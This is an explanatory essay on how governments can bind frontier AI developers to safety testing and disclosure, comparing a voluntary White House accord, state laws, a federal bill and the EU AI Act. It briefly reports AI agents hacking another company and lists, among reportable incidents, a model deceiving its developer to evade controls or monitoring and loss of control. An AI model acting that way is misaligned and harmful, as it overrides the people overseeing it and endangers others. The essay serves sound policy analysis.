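# How governments can bind AI developers to safety testing and disclosure

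## What makes a safety obligation binding, and why promises are not enough

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official powers governments use to control how companies build and release the most capable AI systems. It usually applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models above a size threshold set by law, in most cases measured by the computing power used in training. A company that trains, or has begun to train, such a model is a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Legislators want these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and to disclose the results.

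The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on frontier developers. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies mainly on companies' voluntary commitments. Pressure on that approach grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), members of both parties proposed bills in response to the incident.

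### Binding obligations

A binding obligation is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce against a firm that never agreed to it. A contract falls short of this because a court will enforce it only against a company that signed it. Courts and regulators normally cannot enforce a public pledge, which a company chooses whether to make and can usually withdraw.

Anyone who drafts a binding scheme has to settle five matters:

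- which companies owe the duty, since a developer just outside the definition owes nothing;
- what those companies must do, in words precise enough that an outsider could tell whether they did it;
- who checks, and with what access to the models and the records;
- what happens to a company that breaches the duty;
- what happens when a company rejects the terms altogether.

Voluntary schemes have no answer to the last of these, because a refusal simply ends the matter.

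The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a working model of how American law can make safeguards binding rather than merely promised. It reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks and can demand safeguards. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former member of its staff explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee negotiates the terms, but the companies know that it has legal authority over their deal.

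### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The main federal arrangement for frontier developers is a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

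The list of safeguards is sensible, but the Accord has problems on the five matters above. It reaches only the companies that signed it, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several people who attended the same White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. The duties are also weakly worded. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The former CFIUS negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out those two words, because nobody could show that a company had broken a duty worded that way. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a related complaint from the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, that the document neither defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls" nor provides a way to measure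 them.

The Accord also leaves checking largely to the firms. It provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the companies don't have to publish their audit results and face no penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

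On 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for some of this. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker, because each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

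The dates improve on the September text because a journalist or a senator can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, whereas nobody can check a belief about what companies should do. But the "minimum internal standards" are still undefined, so a company could meet the deadline for them with a weak document.

Suppose a signatory has no outside auditor by 1 January. The Accord gives no agency the power to make the company hire one, and nobody can fine or sue the company for breaking the Accord. The White House could criticise it and the other signatories could complain. Congress might treat the failure as a reason to legislate. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' own statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". General law offers one indirect route, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against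 deceptive business practices and has done so against companies that broke their published privacy promises. However, it would need a specific statement that misled customers, and hiring an auditor late would not be enough by itself.

### How earlier promises fared

Before the Accord, in July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from several of the same companies on security testing, information sharing and the detection of AI-generated content. These did some good. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, from November 2024, cites progress reports from Google and Salesforce, and an MIT Technology Review assessment that found advances in adversarial testing and cybersecurity but less progress on public reporting of what systems could do. It is unclear how much of this the companies would have done anyway. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether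 they would keep the commitments under the incoming Trump administration, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

In Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, says the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and in June 2026 he signed one that set up a voluntary review of models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A duty imposed by executive order can therefore be binding and still end when a new president takes office.

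Anthropic is a clearer case of a company revising its own promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that commitment in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

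Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because a company that stops alone while a rival is close behind may lose its position without making anyone safer. But the promise depended on what competitors were doing, which Anthropic cannot control, and no outside body had a say in the change.

### Two firms and a month of testing

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has called the difficulty a "collective action problem" in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

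Firms A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either test it for a month first or skip testing. The market is worth 20 units of profit, which they split evenly if they release together. A month's head start moves 5 units from the slower firm to the faster one. An untested model may cause a serious incident. The expected cost of this risk is 2 units to the firm that released the model and 1 unit to its rival, since customers would grow warier of both. If both skip testing, each earns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 units.

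The last column adds a law that requires the month of testing, with an expected penalty of 4 units for skipping it.

| Firm A | Firm B | Profits without a rule (A, B) | Profits with an enforceable rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Skips | Tests | 13, 4 | 9, 4 |
| Tests | Skips | 4, 13 | 4, 9 |
| Skips | Skips | 7, 7 | 3, 3 |

Without the rule, A earns 10 by testing and 13 by skipping if B tests. If B skips, A earns 4 by testing and 7 by skipping. Skipping earns A 3 more in both cases, which is the head start of 5 less the 2 units of risk that A itself bears. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and each earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. The table excludes harm to the public. Including it would make the outcome worse but would not change either firm's choice.

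Trust does not solve this, because with these payoffs A does better by skipping testing even when it is certain that B will test. Even a sincere promise from B therefore does not change A's incentive. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for the two governments only when each is confident that the other is constrained too, but that confidence is not enough for A and B.

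Under the rule, each firm earns more by testing, whatever the other does. If B tests, A now earns 10 by testing and 9 by skipping; if B skips, A earns 4 by testing and 3 by skipping. Both firms therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 3 units more than in the unregulated race. This works only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the 3 units a firm gains by skipping. A regulator that catches half of all violations therefore needs a penalty above 6 units.

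This may be partly why some developers have asked for regulation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and, Nautilus reports, said the most effective way to achieve this would be to regulate all frontier AI companies in the United States.

The example depends on assumptions that may not hold, and relaxing some of them favours the voluntary approach. The most important is that the firms compete only once. Suppose they compete over many releases, and each responds to a skipped test by skipping its own tests from then on. A firm that skips now gains 3 units once and loses 3 on every later release. If it values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the gain once *d* is above one half. Patient rivals could therefore keep testing without a law. But each would have to notice when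 the other skipped, and the Accord's signatories need not publish their audits. Each would also have to expect the race to continue, because a firm that thinks the next model will settle it has little reason to worry about later releases.

The dilemma also disappears if a firm bears enough of the risk itself. If a firm expected to lose more than 5 units from an incident it caused, through lawsuits or lost customers, it would test without prompting.

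The case for the rule also depends on other assumptions. A third developer beyond the rule's reach, perhaps abroad, could skip the month and take business from both A and B. The rule would still lower the risk from A's and B's models, but they would lose sales, and one of them might move or lobby for repeal. The rule also fails if the regulator cannot tell a real month of testing from a nominal one. And if the tests are too poor to find anything a developer would act on, both firms lose a month and the risk stays the same.

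### The main instruments and their status

Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie surveyed the American rules in late November 2026 and found that states had enacted duties, but federal proposals for mandatory audits, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms had not yet become law. In Europe, the AI Act is in force, but the EU has deferred parts of it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

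| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Enacted and in force in stages; some duties deferred |
| SB 53 | California | Enacted; in effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted; yearly compliance audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | United States (federal) | Bill introduced 23 July 2026; not law |
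| AI Kill Switch Act | United States (federal) | Bill introduced 23 July 2026; not law |
| MONITOR proposal | United States (federal) | Not law |
| SAFE AI proposal | United States (federal) | Not law |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the broadest of the federal proposals. Restrepo (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. Its lead sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

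That timetable now looks optimistic. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described several bills and discussion drafts in circulation, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should displace those of the states. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to start again in a Democratic-controlled Congress that begins four weeks before the Accord's last deadline.

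## Deciding which developers are covered

Frontier AI laws impose broadly similar requirements but apply to different companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington research institute, finds that they converge on safety plans, risk assessments and public disclosure but differ in what they cover. Small differences in how laws define a covered developer matter because there are few frontier companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a definition that misses two of them misses at least a fifth.

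### Five tests and what they measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. Legislators like this measure because developers plan it before a training run begins, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. An inspector can also check a developer's figure against the chips used and how long they ran. But compute is an input, so it is only a proxy for what the model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updating it.

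Revenue is easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts, and it shows roughly who can afford to comply. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has any customers. Some proposals count only revenue from AI, which is hard to separate at a company that uses AI throughout its search and advertising business.

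A threshold based on development spending covers laboratories that have no customers, but it needs rules on which costs count. A draft statute by Ball relies on ordinary accounting rules and counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over years. Companies therefore can't use that accounting choice to shrink the total, but they must still apportion the cost of a data centre that both trains models and serves customers.

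Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about, because it reflects what the model can do. But nobody knows what a model can do until the developer has trained it and someone has tested it well.

The last test is whether the developer or its model has a link to the territory. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to the National Law Review. A company that sells worldwide meets this test almost everywhere. The test is less effective against a company that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it out of the local market. How far a state may regulate such companies is partly a constitutional question.

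### The thresholds in the texts

| Scheme | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations (a presumption) | None | In force |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | Enacted |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Enacted |
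| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | Bill |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research and development spending above $1 billion a year | Proposal |

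The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed number, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. Unlike the American figures, the European one, 10^25 operations, only creates a presumption that a model passing it has these capabilities. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure.

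California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a fixed threshold ten times higher. Both laws count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning, and include the revenue of affiliated companies, as Mondaq's *Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* and the National Law Review describe. New York also exempts qualifying research by accredited colleges and universities in the state. The definitions in Illinois's SB 315 are similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All these laws place more obligations on larger developers.

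The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern with one more tier. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor. To move up, a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Both use 36-month totals that include affiliates and are recalculated on the first day of every month. Spread evenly over the three years, the minimums for the large tier are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. A June discussion draft set a revenue minimum for every frontier developer, but the July bill removed it from the base tier.

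Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would cover developers who meet the compute test and either of the money tests. It later turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which it shared privately with some members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) uses the framework's figures to describe who the rules would cover.

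### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies all sell access to their models in Europe, California and New York.

- A large laboratory trained its biggest model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned $8 billion last year and $14 billion over three years, and spent $9 billion and $20 billion on AI development over the same periods.
- A well-funded start-up trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It earned $10 million last year and $15 million over three years, but spent $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion.
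- A fine-tuning firm downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy). Another company had trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the firm used 4 × 10^24 more to adapt it. It earned $700 million last year, all from AI, and $1.5 billion over three years, and spent $100 million and $200 million.

| Scheme | Large laboratory | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|
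| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Not covered for its changes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer only (revenue too low) | Probably outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | Frontier developer only (revenue too low) | Probably outside |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered through its spending | Probably outside |

The start-up owes only the basic duties in the American laws and the FRONTIER Act, although it has spent two and a half times the large tier's minimum. The bill's large tier requires high revenue as well as high spending. If either were enough, the start-up would count as a large frontier developer. A revenue floor makes sense as protection for small firms that could not afford an audit, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford one. The revenue condition therefore seems to do little in the large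 tier except leave out companies like this one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a test of 10^26 operations and $100 million of spending in the past year, with no revenue condition, and the start-up would meet it.

The fine-tuning firm, by contrast, has plenty of revenue, and its model may be nearly as capable as the laboratory's, but it did little of the training itself. Whether the American texts cover the firm depends on whether they attribute the original 2 × 10^26 operations to it. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" towards a model's total, so the adapted model looks like a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model using the required amount of compute, and this firm used only 4 percent of that amount. New York's definition is also based on the compute the developer used or intended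 to use. The natural reading excludes the firm, but a regulator could use the wording to argue otherwise, and the National Law Review advises firms that fine-tune models to assess their position closely.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are clearer. A firm that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly 17 times what the firm used.

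### How developers and models slip out

Some gains in capability need little additional training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry recommendations that let developers leave the teacher's training out of the count. A student trained with 8 × 10^24 operations falls below even the European threshold, however much computation its teacher used. If one company trained both, the teacher still makes it a frontier developer under the American laws, but duties tied to a particular frontier model might not apply to the student. The gap is bigger when a rival copies the teacher through its public outputs, because the rival may never have crossed the threshold itself.

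Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that developers now combine several models with other software and hardware. A system's abilities depend increasingly on this "scaffolding" and on the compute used to run it, but a training threshold measures neither.

EU and US legislation differ on models that stay inside the company. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. If the start-up stopped selling its model and used it only to write its own software, it would have a strong argument that the AI Act no longer applied. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, training the model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, although some duties begin only when it releases the model to others.

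A rich company could also hide its size by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue, so the laws count affiliates' revenue. SB 53 covers any person with control "directly or indirectly", in the text published by Counsel Stack. The U.S. House of Representatives text is narrower. Each part of its definition refers to control through an intermediary, which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but Congress should fix it because the tiers depend on the definition. Minority investors are harder to classify. Ball's draft treats a holding of 25 percent as control, so an investor with 30 percent of a start-up would add its own revenue to the start-up's total. Under SB 53, a regulator would have to show that 30 percent amounted to control.

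After a developer releases a model's weights openly, the law still covers that developer, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and most firms that adapt them are not covered. The practical time to act is therefore before release. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. Counting a model's original compute against everyone who adapts it would formally cover those firms, but it would also bring in thousands of small firms and hobbyists.

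Fixed thresholds also become less accurate over time, for two reasons. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed a given threshold, including companies whose models are no longer near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as perhaps the most common criticism of the compute trigger in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. Its sponsors responded by adding a $100 million training-cost threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let capable models fall below the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold, and would fall below the European one after four. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the companies behind the frontier, but it would also exclude more of these capable models.

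### Changing the numbers by rule

The usual remedy is to let a public body update the thresholds. The AI Act lets the Commission do this, for reasons such as improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's legislators instead removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, both to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The new figure reflects a political bargain more than any finding about risk, and SB 53 leaves only a yearly reassessment.

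The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, with a review at least every two years, but never lower them. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a more efficient method produced dangerous models at 2 × 10^25 operations, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

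The objection to a wider power is that an official could impose duties, backed by heavy penalties, on companies Congress never meant to cover. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls rulemaking "very strong in FRONTIER, almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". He prefers the stronger version but accepts that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse it. Congress could limit the danger by letting officials raise or lower the computing threshold only within fixed bounds, such as a floor of 10^25 operations, since a general threshold is a clumsy way to single out one firm.

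### Regulating the model or the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by characteristics of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. They point to financial services and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms because the risky products change too quickly to regulate one by one. A company-wide rule also covers risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a valuable algorithm. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* adds that treating near-identical models separately can lead to pointless repetition, and suggests regulating developers or families of models instead.

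The strongest argument for a spending trigger is that a company that spends billions at the frontier this year will probably do so next year, whatever its models look like. But the trigger would miss a developer that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. It would also catch a carmaker spending a billion dollars on self-driving software unless the law counted only frontier AI spending, as Ball's draft does, which would again require a definition of frontier AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act already mix the two approaches, using compute to determine who is a frontier developer and money to determine how many obligations it has.

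Dollar thresholds are no more stable than compute thresholds. Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million in an earlier proposal, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, while its 2026 framework uses $500 million. A high threshold spares smaller firms the compliance burden, but it also exempts a developer whose models become dangerous before its revenue reaches the threshold.

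### Testing for capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Anthropic also expects that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. A capability-based definition would address the problem of numerical thresholds becoming outdated better than any other remedy.

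Deciding coverage by testing what a model can do also has drawbacks. A developer needs to know its duties, especially any duty to protect the model from theft, before training ends and the finished model can be tested. A test can miss an ability that appears later with better tools, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to prefer a low score. A definition tied to the most advanced models, as in Europe, can stop covering a model once better ones come out, even if it could still help make a biological weapon.

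A capability test therefore works better as an addition to the compute threshold than as a replacement. It could extend the law to a model below the threshold once someone showed that the model was dangerous, without exempting any model above it. The fine-tuning firm is the obvious one to run the test, but a law that does not cover the firm does not require it to, so a public body would have to find and test the model first.

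## What developers must disclose

The laws mostly require paperwork from the developers they cover. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois also require developers to register. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups the three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Much of the laws' wording is identical because New York and Illinois borrowed from California's.

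According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start later. The RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January, so for now developers owe these duties only in California.

### The safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The three laws define that risk as a foreseeable and material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

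California's SB 53, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists ten topics for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and the risks of internal use. The developer must publish the framework on its website and review it every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's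 signature.

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the three laws requires an official to approve the redactions.

Checking whether a developer follows its published framework requires access to the company. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits by contractors that the developer pays. These auditors may see unredacted documents,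 but the state normally receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, so the auditors will see more than the attorney general.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. The redaction rules are the same as for frameworks.

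The start-up from the previous section, which spent $2.5 billion on AI but earned little, has to disclose only the basic list. Its transparency report could leave out risk and still comply with all three laws. Large developers' reports are more useful, but in them each company summarizes its own assessments, and outside readers cannot rerun the tests. A developer may also put the information in a longer document, such as the system cards that companies already publish with their models.

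### Internal use

A developer must produce a transparency report only when it releases a model to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company does not trigger one. For internal use, the laws require a large frontier developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that other schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

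The state receives only a summary of the assessment, and the duty doesn't entitle officials to the underlying test results. Public-records laws don't cover these summaries, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with what the company has published. This secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But it means only officials can check the summaries, and the quality of that check depends on how capable they are.

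### Incident reports

All frontier developers, including small ones, must report critical safety incidents. The three laws define four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

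Only the last can occur before anyone suffers harm.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, points out. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts them from either a reasonable belief or a determination that an incident has occurred. A developer that reports late could argue that the later of the two applies.

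If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, so officials may learn of incidents that a developer has not reported. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but each state will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

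### Registration

New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts for officials. For a private company, the owners include anyone with 5 percent or more. Each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and the companies share the cost of running the scheme.

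Although the wording resembles that of a licence, neither law makes acceptance of a registration depend on the model's safety. Registration is still useful because it establishes who owes the duties and gives officials a contact. Officials can also verify a registration more easily than anything in a safety framework, because they can compare it with company records. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

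### The regimes compared

The EU requires developers to disclose more to its regulator than to the public. A developer whose model reaches the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold must notify the European Commission, keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice accept precise deadlines and also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks.

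| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; changes within 30 days | Same, "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | No general duty to publish; code signatories send it to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Documentation for the AI Office on request; public summary of training content |
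| Summary of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or on the developer's schedule | Every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | Every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | No separate duty |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
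| Registration | None | Renewed every 2 years | Renewed every year | Notice to the Commission within 2 weeks |

New York's list of required disclosures may grow without a new law. The office that runs the scheme, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can make rules and may consider requiring developers to deliver their frameworks directly or to provide more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has the narrower power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own.

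### A stolen model

Suppose that in February 2027 thieves copy the weights of a model belonging to the large laboratory from the previous section. All four regimes cover the laboratory, and it has also signed the EU's code.

| Time | What happens | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February, 09:00 | Monitoring software flags a large overnight transfer | Nobody yet |
| Monday, 15:00 (hour 6) | Engineers confirm that the thieves have the complete weights | EU AI Office, within 5 days under the code; no state |
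| Wednesday, 15:00 (hour 54) | Police tell the laboratory that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, that a patient suffered an injury as a result, and that more hospitals are under attack | The theft is now a critical safety incident in all three states |
| Thursday, 15:00 (hour 78) | The 24-hour period ends | An authority able to act on the danger, such as the police |
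| Saturday, 15:00 (hour 126) | The 72-hour periods and the code's 5 days end | New York's office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general; the EU AI Office |
| Thursday 18 February | The 15-day period ends | California's Office of Emergency Services |

For the first two days, the laboratory does not have to file an incident report with any of the three states, even though criminals have a dangerous model. If nobody were ever hurt, it might never have to file one. The 24-hour duty doesn't change this, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft counts as one only after someone is injured. Even if the police had warned the laboratory on Tuesday that the thieves were preparing to attack hospitals, the state laws would not have required it to tell anyone.

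A sensible company would call the police on Monday anyway, but one that fears bad publicity might wait. A reporting duty is meant to remove the option of waiting.

The California date is also the least certain. The laboratory could claim it discovered the incident only when its own investigators linked the injury to the stolen copy. If they made that link on 17 February, the deadline would move to 4 March, more than a month after the theft.

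Removing the injury condition for theft would fix most of this, but the reporting duty would be too broad if it also covered every kind of unauthorised access. An engineer who opens the wrong folder and finds the weights has accessed them without permission, and hundreds of reports like that would bury the serious ones. A duty to report the copying of complete weights outside the company would avoid this.

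### Following a plan and meeting a standard

SB 53 makes large developers write, publish and follow a plan, so a developer can comply by following a weak one. A law could instead set minimum requirements for the plan, such as a month of outside testing or a stated level of security for model weights, and treat a plan that falls short as a breach.

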